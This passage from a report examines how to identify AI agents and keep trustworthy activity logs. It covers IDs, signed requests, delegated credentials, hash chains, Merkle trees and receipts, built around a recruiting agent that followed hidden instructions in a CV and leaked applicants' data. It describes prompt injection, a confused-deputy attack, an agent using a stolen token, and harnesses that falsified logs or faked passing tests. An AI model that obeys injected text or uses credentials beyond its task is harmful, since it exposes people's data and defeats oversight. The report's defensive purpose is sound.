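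The same paper would attach an "agent card" with further information. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents, and the particular copy, including its tools, permissions and goals. It could also name the user, the developer and the company that supplies the computing power. If the recruiting agent's card listed only applicants and staff as recipients, a mail service that read the card would have reason to question a message sending hundreds of people's details to a stranger.

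Hiring is also one of the paper's examples. An agent that screens and hires people over a long period may be biased in a way that no single employer notices, because the pattern appears only across many companies. If hiring records included a product identifier, an authority could compare results from every employer using the same version. An instance identifier would add little, because the authority would be looking for a pattern across copies.

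*IDs for AI Systems* suggests a simple two-part identifier, with one part naming the system and the other the instance. The ID would link to documentation of the system, a database of its incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to carry out scam calls, and the agent starts sub-agents with several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could also try to trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might only save time in this case.

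The ID can show different information to different people. A website might see only the name of the company running the agent, while an authority could obtain the user's identity for an investigation. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for checking who a person or company is and then connecting that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and disclose it only when necessary. Similarly, a witness can note a car's number plate without learning the owner's name.

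Their paper also proposes certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for something about the agent, such as the tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. Certificates can mislead if nobody checks the certifier. The paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

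Governments could require banks to ask for an identifier before an agent makes a large payment. Online services could limit the number of requests from agents without one, and cloud companies could ask customers that run very large numbers of agents to adopt identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with services still open to agents without IDs. The recruiting agent would fall within that scope because it emails people outside the firm.

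### From a name to a signature

A plain name in a request is weak evidence of the sender's identity, because any program can copy it. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent an ID and attribute it to somebody else, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections, which most websites already use, prevent the alteration. The operator needs a digital signature that covers the request itself to deal with the other two attacks.

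A digital signature uses two linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Major and Meunier (2025), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, apply this method to programs that visit websites. Major works at Google and Meunier at Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. In outline, the method works like this:

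1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software signs selected parts of it, such as the address of the site it is visiting.
3. The request carries the signature and a line called Signature-Agent, which tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody changed the signed parts or signed them with a different key.
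5. The signed parts can include a random value that the agent uses only once. If an attacker copies the whole request and sends it again, the site can recognise the repeated value and reject it.

Such a signature might have shortened the Philadelphia case, in which the police learned only after eleven weeks that a false tip had come from one of Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic had signed its test traffic and the police website had recorded the signature, the police could have identified the company the day the tip arrived.

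The signature proves that whoever made the request had the operator's private key. It identifies the recruiter who started a task only if the operator adds that information, and it does not show that the recruiter authorized what the agent did.

### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

A delegated credential is a signed statement that a particular user has allowed a particular agent to do certain things. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) bases these credentials on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar application reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, and many sites use it to let people log in with a Google account.

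Both standards work with tokens, small data files that a program presents instead of a password. In the recruiting example, the proposal would use three of them:

1. The recruiter logs in to the staffing firm's identity provider, the service that manages its accounts. The provider issues a user token that states who the recruiter is.
2. The recruiter, or software acting in the background, registers the agent with the same provider. An agent token gives the agent's unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limits.
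3. The recruiter signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their fingerprints, and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the mail service. The service checks that the signatures are valid, that the delegation token matches this user and this agent, and that the requested action is within the permission.

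If the mail service keeps a record of this check, it can later show that the agent sent the message and that the recruiter had authorised the agent. If the agent uses the recruiter's own token, the record doesn't distinguish the agent from the recruiter. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is working on a similar approach called "on behalf of", in which a token names the user in one field and the agent in another.

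The permission has to be precise enough for a computer to check. South and colleagues distinguish limiting the task ("screen the applicants") from limiting the resources the agent can use, such as particular folders or web addresses. They recommend resource limits as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the model. A language model could translate the recruiter's plain instructions into such limits, and the recruiter would review them before they took effect.

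A rule that the agent may write only to addresses in the applicant database would have blocked the email that caused the leak, unless the attacker had applied under the same address. A permission to "send email for the recruiter" would have allowed the email, and every signature would have been valid. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but cannot establish what the agent will do next.

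Sub-agents make the checks harder. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the standard, would require services to validate the whole chain of delegation, with no step granting more than the one before. The sub-agent that read the CVs could then have been allowed to open files but not to send email. But in the leak it did not need permission to send email, because it passed the attacker's instructions to the main agent, which had that permission. Narrower permissions limit what each agent can do directly, but they do not stop one agent from misleading another.

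Such a chain is also hard to verify in practice. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the permission back to the person who first gave it. Services describe permissions in different words, so a program cannot reliably tell whether "manage messages" at one company is broader than "send mail" at another. The survey also found that a tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to tools, carries no verifiable reference to the user's consent. The mail company could therefore confirm that a call was valid but not show who had approved it.

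### The state of the standards

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken over the proposed method for signing web requests. Meunier and Major published *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) as a working-group draft in September. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless they renew or replace it. Companies can already build to it, but the group can still change it, so they may have to rebuild later.

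A related proposal from May, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (IETF, 2026), would let an operator publish a card with a bot's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. The registry in its title would list the kinds of information a card can contain, not agents or their owners. The proposal is an individual draft and does not have the IETF's endorsement.

Other work focuses on each running copy of an agent. A draft called AIMS would give each copy a short-lived certificate. Before issuing one, the system would check details of the requesting program, such as which software package it is running, so that another program on the same machine could not get the agent's certificate just by asking for it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses the underlying technology in production. The draft itself was unfinished in April 2026, when its security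 section still read "TODO Security".

The American standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February 2026, consists mostly of questions. They include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how companies should issue, update and revoke its keys. The recruiting agent would probably need both a task-based identity, which would suit an investigator looking for one trace, and a fixed one, which would make it easier to notice that the same agent had caused trouble before.

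The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The announcement also mentions a planned demonstration project, but NIST's project page describes it only as a possibility on which NIST wants advice. Neither the paper nor a demonstration would require a company to identify its agents.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency goes further in its addendum on agents, which treats identity spoofing as a distinct threat. It advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and authenticate them with short-lived tokens. It also advises against letting one agent pass its privileges to another without explicit authorisation. A registry inside one organisation is much easier to build than one for the whole internet, and with one the staffing firm would have known which of its accounts belonged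 to agents.

### Registration platforms in China

China has made agent identity part of national policy. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. The Opinions are a policy document and do not bind companies by themselves.

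In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), item 4 calls on the authorities to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". These platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and publish what they can do. They would also make an agent's developer, deployment method, interfaces and compliance certificates searchable. Most of this information concerns the product and firm levels. The text does not specify whether each running copy would have its own identity, who would operate the platforms or whether registration would be compulsory.

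Item 7 proposes exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in "key application scenarios", which the document does not define. The document's governance sections set no retention period for logs, so a company in China would still have to look to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which sets a six-month minimum.

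The Opinions also call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. A delegated credential could record which decisions a user has authorised, although the Opinions do not prescribe one.

Item 11 contains the strictest measures and ties supervision to an agent's use and possible impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to apply measures such as filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the document relies on self-assessment, reports, supervision by platforms and industry self-regulation.

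If a regulator recalled the version of the recruiting agent that obeyed hidden text, the provider would have to identify every customer still using it. The Opinions do not make clear whether a private company's recruiting agent would be subject to filing or recall. The authorities could treat recruitment as sensitive because it affects people's livelihoods, or they could treat the agent as an office tool.

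TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, consulted on draft security requirements for interactions between agents from 29 July to 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft covers authentication, access control, secure communication, agent registration and discovery, and tool use. USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026) describes the draft as guidance for companies that provide agents or tools. The draft belongs to the same series of practice guidelines as TC260's non-binding July advice on deploying agents.

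The draft aims to reduce identity spoofing, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent's false output misleads others. Authentication helps most with spoofing. It would not have stopped the four agents that spent days looking for a contact list that did not exist, because every message came from a genuine agent, though it could have shown which of them created the empty file that the others took as evidence.

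### Trading algorithms in the EU

EU financial rules already require firms to identify software that makes investment decisions. Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to report their transactions in a wide range of financial instruments to the authorities by the end of the next working day. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, the report must identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. People are reported by their identification codes, and algorithms by codes that the firm assigns to them.

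The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use that identifier consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. A separate code identifies the firm. If a person and an algorithm both helped carry out the transaction, the firm uses criteria it set in advance to decide which was primarily responsible.

A similar field in the staffing firm's records would show that the recruiting agent, not recruiter 31, had decided to send the email. The firm would still be identified as the party to ask, and legal responsibility would remain a separate question.

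The securities rules are encouraging because they show that firms can attach an algorithm's identity to each decision even when trading is fast and automated. They also work without a public register of algorithms, since each firm assigns its own codes and the authority asks the firm for details. But investment firms need a licence and report in a fixed format, whereas anyone can run an agent on the open internet, and its next action may be a payment, an email or an attack on a volunteer programmer. The trading code also identifies only the algorithm, so investigators have to use times and order records to find the particular run.

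American derivatives regulation offers another model. Chan and colleagues point out that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their positions across accounts and brokers. A similar threshold could exempt small users of agents. It would work better for harms that grow with volume, such as market manipulation, than for harms like the staffing firm's leak, which took a single email.

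### Agents without identifiers and stolen credentials

Identifiers appear least useful against the people most likely to cause harm, because those people can leave them out. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, gave it its own accounts and stayed anonymous. Supporters of identifiers reply that agents need online services, which can set conditions for access. GitHub, for example, could require the owner of any account run by an agent to identify themselves to GitHub. It would not have to publish the owner's name, but it could contact the owner or disclose the name if a court ordered it.

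This reply works only if the service can recognise an agent. An agent using an ordinary browser can look like a person, and tests for telling humans from software become less reliable as models improve. A service could ask everyone for proof of identity before a risky action, but that would burden people to solve a problem caused by agents. The requirement is therefore most realistic for bank transfers and similar actions, where customers already identify themselves, and least realistic for posting a comment.

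A different danger is that a stolen credential can make the evidence point to an innocent party. In the PocketOS case, the coding agent found a valid token in a file, and the hosting company accepted it. A token tied to a private key would have been harder to misuse, because the service would also have required a fresh signature made with that key. This protection fails if the key is in the same file. Some companies therefore keep credentials in a separate "vault", which sends the request on the agent's behalf or gives it a short-lived token for one action.

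*IDs for AI Systems* accepts that theft will still happen and concludes that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive. The staffing firm could compare the identifier on the email with its provider's trace and the mail company's delivery record. If the email did not appear in the trace, someone else might have used the agent's credential.

### Models that anyone can download

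Many proposals assume that a company runs the agent and can attach an identifier to its requests. When a person downloads a model and runs an agent at home, there is no such company. The maker of the model may never know that the agent exists, and the user can remove any identifier built into the software.

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests free tools that let such users obtain identifiers. Its example is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections normal. A similar service for agents would keep honest users from being shut out when websites begin to ask for identifiers. It would help less with attribution, because Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address but not who the applicant is. A similar certificate for agents would show that two requests came from the same key holder but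 might not identify the person behind them.

Cloud companies could identify customers that run large numbers of agents on rented computers. A single agent on a home computer would escape this check and can still seriously harm a victim. An investigator would have to rely on records from the services it used, as Shambaugh relied on GitHub's public records.

### Anonymity and surveillance

People have good reasons to act anonymously online. A whistleblower might use an agent to search documents and contact a journalist, and an identifier linking the agent to their legal identity could put them in danger. Even an identifier with no name attached can expose someone if many websites record it, because the combined records show what the agent did across those sites. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to the cookies that track people between websites.

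One answer is to reveal only what the recipient needs. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder disclose selected facts. An agent could use one to prove that it acts for a real person without naming that person. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stronger method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It can also prevent websites from working out that two visits came from the same agent.

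That protection also hinders investigators. If an agent harms people through five services, investigators need to link its activity across all five, which this method is meant to prevent. An intermediary that could restore the link under a court order would be a compromise, but users would have to trust it, and a thief who broke into it would obtain the identities of everyone it protected. Anonymity seems better suited to ordinary browsing, and a recoverable identity to agents that move large sums or handle hundreds of applicants' data.

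States could also use identifiers for surveillance. As agents take over people's shopping, correspondence and research, records of agent activity will reveal what their users do, and a few companies that run most agents would hold much of this information. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes giving investigators only the detail they need and requiring them to show a compelling reason before they obtain identifiable records. It adds that an independent third party may have to approve the request. Users or their representatives could also control the data through a trust.

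These safeguards depend on courts and other institutions that can refuse a government's request. A signature method like the IETF's reduces the risk somewhat, because operators publish their own keys and no central body has to record every visit. A national registration platform could increase the risk if it linked each agent to its user and recorded the agent's activity. China's Opinions mention information about developers and deployment but not a register of users, and they leave the design open. A register limited to products would be enough for a recall and would reveal little about users.

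Mandatory identifiers could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If banks and websites accepted only agents from a few approved providers, users would have to choose among those providers even if their logging was intrusive or their agents worked poorly in the user's language. Open standards and free certificates would help smaller providers and people who run their own agents, as long as services accepted those certificates.

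## Activity logs that outsiders can trust

An identifier can lead an investigator to the right trace, but the company that wrote the trace may be the one under investigation. If the applicants sued over the staffing firm's leak, the main evidence would be a log that the agent's provider had written, stored and handed over. An outsider can rely on such a log only if it has three properties:

- it is complete, so no relevant event is missing;
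- it is intact, so nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it;
- it is accessible, so the right outsiders, such as an authority or the deployer, can read it.

An intact log may still be incomplete, for example if the provider's software never recorded outgoing email. Even an intact and complete log is of no use to an applicant if the provider refuses to show it.

### The proposal for activity logs

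In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose that companies record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its exchanges with tools and other agents. The logs could also cover changes to the agent, such as a model update. There might be separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning and memory, because different readers need different parts.

Both the company that runs the agent for its users (the provider, in the recruiting example) and the tool operator would keep these logs. The company's log can show how a tool's result affected the agent's later steps. The tool operator's log shows more clearly what the tool itself did.

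The amount of detail would rise with the risk. A company might record only summaries or a sample of actions for a low-risk agent, while a regulator could require a full record of everything a high-risk agent does. The paper does not specify the levels in between. A list of bookings might be enough for an agent that only schedules interviews, but one that ranks applicants and emails strangers might need a log of every tool call and the text that led to it.

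Logs may also have to outlast the agent. Some harms appear late, and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory, in which case investigators would have to link the two agents' logs. The paper does not suggest how long to keep logs.

Later guidance is more specific about what to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These records would help connect the leaked email to CV 187, to the extent that the model's account of its own reasoning is accurate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) sets a lower minimum: who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. It also advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content. Such a log would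 show where the applicants' details were sent, but it might not preserve the hidden text.

Detailed logs raise the same surveillance risks as identifiers. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people because a few companies run them centrally. A service sold as keeping no logs may still store them briefly. Google's version kept them for 72 hours when the paper appeared in 2024. A company can block harmful actions in real time without storing logs, which protects customers' privacy but leaves investigators without a record to examine.

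The paper suggests limiting outsiders' access by detail and by quantity. The detail could range from totals alone, to records with the names removed, to fully identifiable records. The quantity could be every record, those that match an approved search, or specific records the outsider has justified requesting. An authority investigating the recruiting agent could start with the number of emails to new addresses under each model version, and request the identifiable trace of task 4471 only after finding something odd. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, because the measures and their harms need more study.

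### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash is a fingerprint of the kind used in the log entries for the leaked email, and there is no practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds such a chain with SHA-256, a widely used hash function:

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁), with h₀ = "GENESIS"

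Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. "GENESIS" is a fixed starting value.

Suppose an employee of the provider wants the leak to look like an internal message, so they replace the attacker's address in the log with the recruiter's. The table shows three of the entries. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones have 64.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
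|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand-over | Summary 12, from CV 187 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Request | Send email; recipient's address (edited) | b04a | 52f9 |
| 3. Result | Mail service accepted the message | e93d | 18c6 |

Whether a checker notices depends on how much of the chain the employee rewrites:

1. If the employee changes only the address, the checker recalculates entry 2 and gets 52f9, but the log still contains b04a. The check fails at entry 2.
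2. If the employee also replaces b04a with 52f9, entry 2 passes. The check now fails at entry 3, because its stored hash depends on b04a.
3. If the employee recalculates entry 3 as well, the whole chain passes. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the final hash is 18c6 instead of e93d, and only someone who kept a copy of e93d can notice.

A hash chain protects against tampering by the provider that keeps it only if someone else holds a recent hash. That hash also reveals whether anyone has removed entries from the end, since a shortened chain would otherwise pass verification. A digital signature does not remove this need if the provider holds the signing key, because the provider can sign the rewritten chain too.

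*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that uses little computation to protect all entries written before an attacker takes over the logging machine. Entries written afterwards are not protected, and investigators may not know when the takeover happened. If the provider was dishonest from the start, the method protects none of the entries, because the provider controlled the machine all along.

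A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected. Article 12 of the AI Act does not expressly require tamper-evident logs. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the IETF's AIMS draft on agent identity would require them. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that follows the draft could therefore prove that the recruiting agent sent an email but not show who it was sent to.

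### Why a million entries need about 20 hashes

Checking one old entry in a chain is slow because the checker has to recalculate every later hash to reach the final one. The provider in the earlier storage example logs 2 million events a day, so an outsider would need the text of millions of events to verify one email, and most of those events would be about other customers.

A tree-structured log, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of websites' security certificates, and point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. It hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains:

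- hash of an entry = H(0 ‖ entry)
- hash of a pair = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

H is the hash function. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

With four entries, the tree has four hashes at the bottom, L1 to L4. The next level has L12, made from L1 and L2, and L34, made from L3 and L4. The root combines L12 and L34. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the provider gives the checker the entry, L1 and L34. The checker calculates L2 from the entry, combines it with L1 to get L12, and combines that with L34. If the result equals a root the checker already trusts, entry 2 is in the log exactly as shown.

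The proof for four entries took two hashes. Each doubling of the entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so eight entries would need three. Twenty doublings give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The provider's six months of logs would contain about 365 million events, which is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so 29 hashes would be enough.

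Short proofs also let the provider give an applicant access to the entries that concern them, and prove that these belong to the full log, without revealing anyone else's CV. The hashes in the proof do not disclose the text behind them unless it is short or predictable enough to guess.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones only at the end. For a million entries, it needs at most 21 hashes. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that outsiders must keep their own copies of old roots, because an operator could otherwise alter a record and recalculate the entire tree. An operator could also show one tree to the staffing firm and a different one to an authority, and the two would discover this only if they compared roots. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues treat each log's operator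 as a party that users have to trust.

The tree-based design is fast enough for the provider's 2 million events a day, which average about 23 a second. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) reports a test in which a log of this design handled more than 1,750 events a second.

### Events that nobody recorded

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a forbidden email that its software does not log. The entries, hashes and signatures are identical, so no check of the log alone can show whether the agent sent the forbidden email.

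Disproving such a claim is easier. If a provider claims that a person approved every outgoing email, one genuine email with no recorded approval disproves it, as long as the record of approvals is complete. The proof assumes that a company may leave events out of its own log but does not invent them, and that records kept by independent parties are accurate.

Companies may also record false events, and a hash doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its log and made its harness write false records while the agent ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. Agents that can write to their own logs might alter them too.

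### Gaps in the logs of existing agents

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building and running agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that allowed only additions, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model judged each framework from its source code and had to quote the relevant lines. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found that no framework qualified.

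To measure what the logs leave out, the researchers ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks with models from three companies. They separately recorded all traffic between harness and model, the programs started and the files changed. They compared 365 unaltered logs with this outside record and found that 33 (9%) would have misled a reader.

Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, a research tool that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, SWE-agent refused the request and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Requests went missing in this way, or because of a rejected argument, in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The omissions were not deliberate, and the logs looked orderly. Because the missing calls were refused attempts, the gap would matter most to an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do.

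The 9% figure can't be generalized to all agents, because one tool accounts for most of it and every task was a programming job of at most seven minutes. A recruiting agent's log might be better or much worse. The study gives stronger evidence that such gaps can't be detected from the log alone.

Neither models nor people could reliably detect altered logs by reading them carefully. The researchers altered one place in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. An investigator who suspects a gap needs a second record to compare with the first.

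### Recording from outside the agent

The simplest second record comes from the software around the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that carries out tool calls signs a receipt for each one with a key that the model cannot reach. If the agent reports a search that never took place, that search has no valid receipt. This guards against tool calls made up by the model but not against a dishonest provider, which controls both the program and the key.

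Dai and colleagues tested their outside record as an auditor would use it, comparing it with the agent's log. An event found only in the outside record points to an omission from the log, and one found only in the log points to a fabrication or a change. In 84 new runs, with all rules fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the exceptions named in advance. That number fell to one only after the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. A company would need to tune the rules to each log format before relying on them. The outside record also takes up about as much space as the logs it checks.

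Whoever runs the outside record could still rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers compared the record with the model company's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. Model developers could provide the same check in a real investigation if it begins before they delete their copies.

Model traffic alone can also mislead. In 11 runs, the researchers had a harness change a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw it, so both the log and the model traffic showed the false result. The separate record of programs exposed the change every time because it contained the test program's own failure signal.

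### Matching the records of tool operators

A mail company or bank normally keeps records for its own purposes, and the agent's provider cannot edit them. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm's agent log lists three outgoing emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent's log passes every hash and signature check. The agent might have sent the fourth email through a route its software did not log, the entry might have been dropped, or a person might have sent the email from the same account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record shows which program sent the email. Giving the agent a separate identity would have settled the question at once.

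The recruiting agent's provider could run this comparison every night, because the result entries in its log contain the mail company's message numbers. Any message on the mail company's list but not in the log would be an omission, and any logged message that the mail company never handled would be a false entry. The comparison would also expose the employee who replaced the attacker's address, since the mail company would still have the real one.

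This remedy works only for actions that pass through somebody else's service. When the sub-agent opened CV 187 in the provider's own storage, no outsider recorded it. Bills provide a limited outside record. If the model developer charged for 31 requests during a task and the log contains 30, the log is missing one, although the bill does not show what that request contained. According to *FALC* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems, usage and billing records may be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model.

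### Signed receipts

Ordinary records at a mail company can also be wrong, and an outsider may have no way to verify them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call. In the recruiting example, the protocol, called Sello, would work like this:

1. The agent calls the mail service and presents a token that contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the staffing firm.
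2. The service sends the email and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the result.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and places it in a public tree-structured log.
4. The owner later looks up the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor its provider can forge such a receipt, because they do not have the mail service's key. Signet, another project that Figuera describes, has both the provider and the mail service sign, so the provider cannot deny making the request and the mail service cannot deny answering it.

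Receipts take little computing time or storage. In Figuera's measurements on a laptop, each one took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and was smaller than half a kilobyte. If each of the provider's 10,000 daily tasks sent one email, the mail service would need 4.5 seconds of computing time a day to create the receipts, which would total 4.7 MB.

An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, a service can conspire with the provider to sign false ones, and the public log's operator can withhold some of them from a search. A receipt contains only a hash of the email, so the staffing firm would still need the email to show what was in it. An authority or applicant would need the firm's help to read the receipt. The main weakness is that no services issued these receipts when Figuera wrote in May 2026, and they had little reason to start. Large customers could demand receipts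 in their contracts, but a staffing firm has little influence over a mail company.

### Copies held by a third party

A provider can protect its log against later edits by regularly giving the latest hash or root to an independent party. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail provides codes for checking whether cloud logs have changed, but the check relies on trust in Amazon, so it is no help in a dispute with Amazon. The paper records its hashes on a blockchain, a technology that China's policy on agents also mentions. A public time-stamping service, which Dai and colleagues used, can serve the same purpose.

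If the recruiting agent's provider deposited a root every hour, the first one after the leak would come at 11:00 on 3 March, 18 minutes later. Checking the log against that root would reveal an edit an employee made the next day, but not one made at 10:50. More frequent deposits would shorten the gap and add almost no data, since each root is only 32 bytes.

Depositing a root does not protect the log entries from deletion. By December 2028 the provider may have lawfully erased them, and nobody can recover their text from the root. A full copy held by a third party would survive, but it would give another company hundreds of CVs and would be subject to the same limits on storing personal data. The provider could reduce that risk by depositing only the linked entries behind each outgoing message, with applicants' names removed.

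### Who gets to read the log

All these checks require access to the log. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Some investigators can examine everything, including the model and its training data. Others can collect logs, prompts and tool calls but not the model. The rest see only the system's inputs and outputs, and depend on the provider for anything more.

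The staffing firm would be close to the lowest level unless its contract let it export the agent's traces. There is no standard for how providers should disclose evidence, which the paper identifies as a gap. Without one, the provider can choose which entries to hand over and in what format, and the firm may not know what else to ask for.

### When a trusted agent is misused

Even a complete and intact log can fail to reveal an attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from a total of five countries wrote in May 2026, gives the example of an agent that manages purchasing and has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted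 agent performed every action, so the organisation notices late. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights manipulates a program that has more.

The log of the recruiting leak would also show an approved tool, a valid credential and a successful result, so a reviewer who looked only for errors or failed logins would miss the leak.

The agencies treat accountability as a separate category of risk. In their example, several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent made a small decision and each log covers only part of the process, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error, or to assign responsibility for it.

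The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. It also advises operators to record which sources an agent consulted, flag differences between its stated intentions and its behaviour, and hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Of these measures, recording sources would help most with the leak. Comparing intentions with behaviour might fail, because an agent that follows hidden instructions may state that it is about to send the file. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out screening job applicants.

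Zhao's invented firm has a stricter rule that would make misuse easier to spot. A person must approve each attachment before it is sent, and a separate server records the approval with the recipient's address and the attachment's hash. Clicking "confirm" in the agent's own chat window does not count as approval. Under that rule, the email of 3 March would have had no matching approval, and comparing the mail company's list with the server's records each night could have exposed it within a day.

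## Reconstruction: working out what an agent did and why

Comparing a mail company's list with an agent's log can show that an email should not have gone out. To work out how the agent came to send it, an investigator then has three tasks, each harder than the last: listing the agent's actions, finding the step that caused the harm, and explaining why the agent took that step.

| Task | Records it needs | Answer in the recruiting example |
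|---|---|---|
| Listing the actions | Tool calls and their results, with times; sub-agents' steps; tool operators' own records | The agent opened several hundred CVs and sent one email outside the firm |
| Finding the harmful step | Links from each step to its inputs, and the text of those inputs; settings of the surrounding systems | Sub-agent 2 included the instructions from CV 187 in summary 12 |
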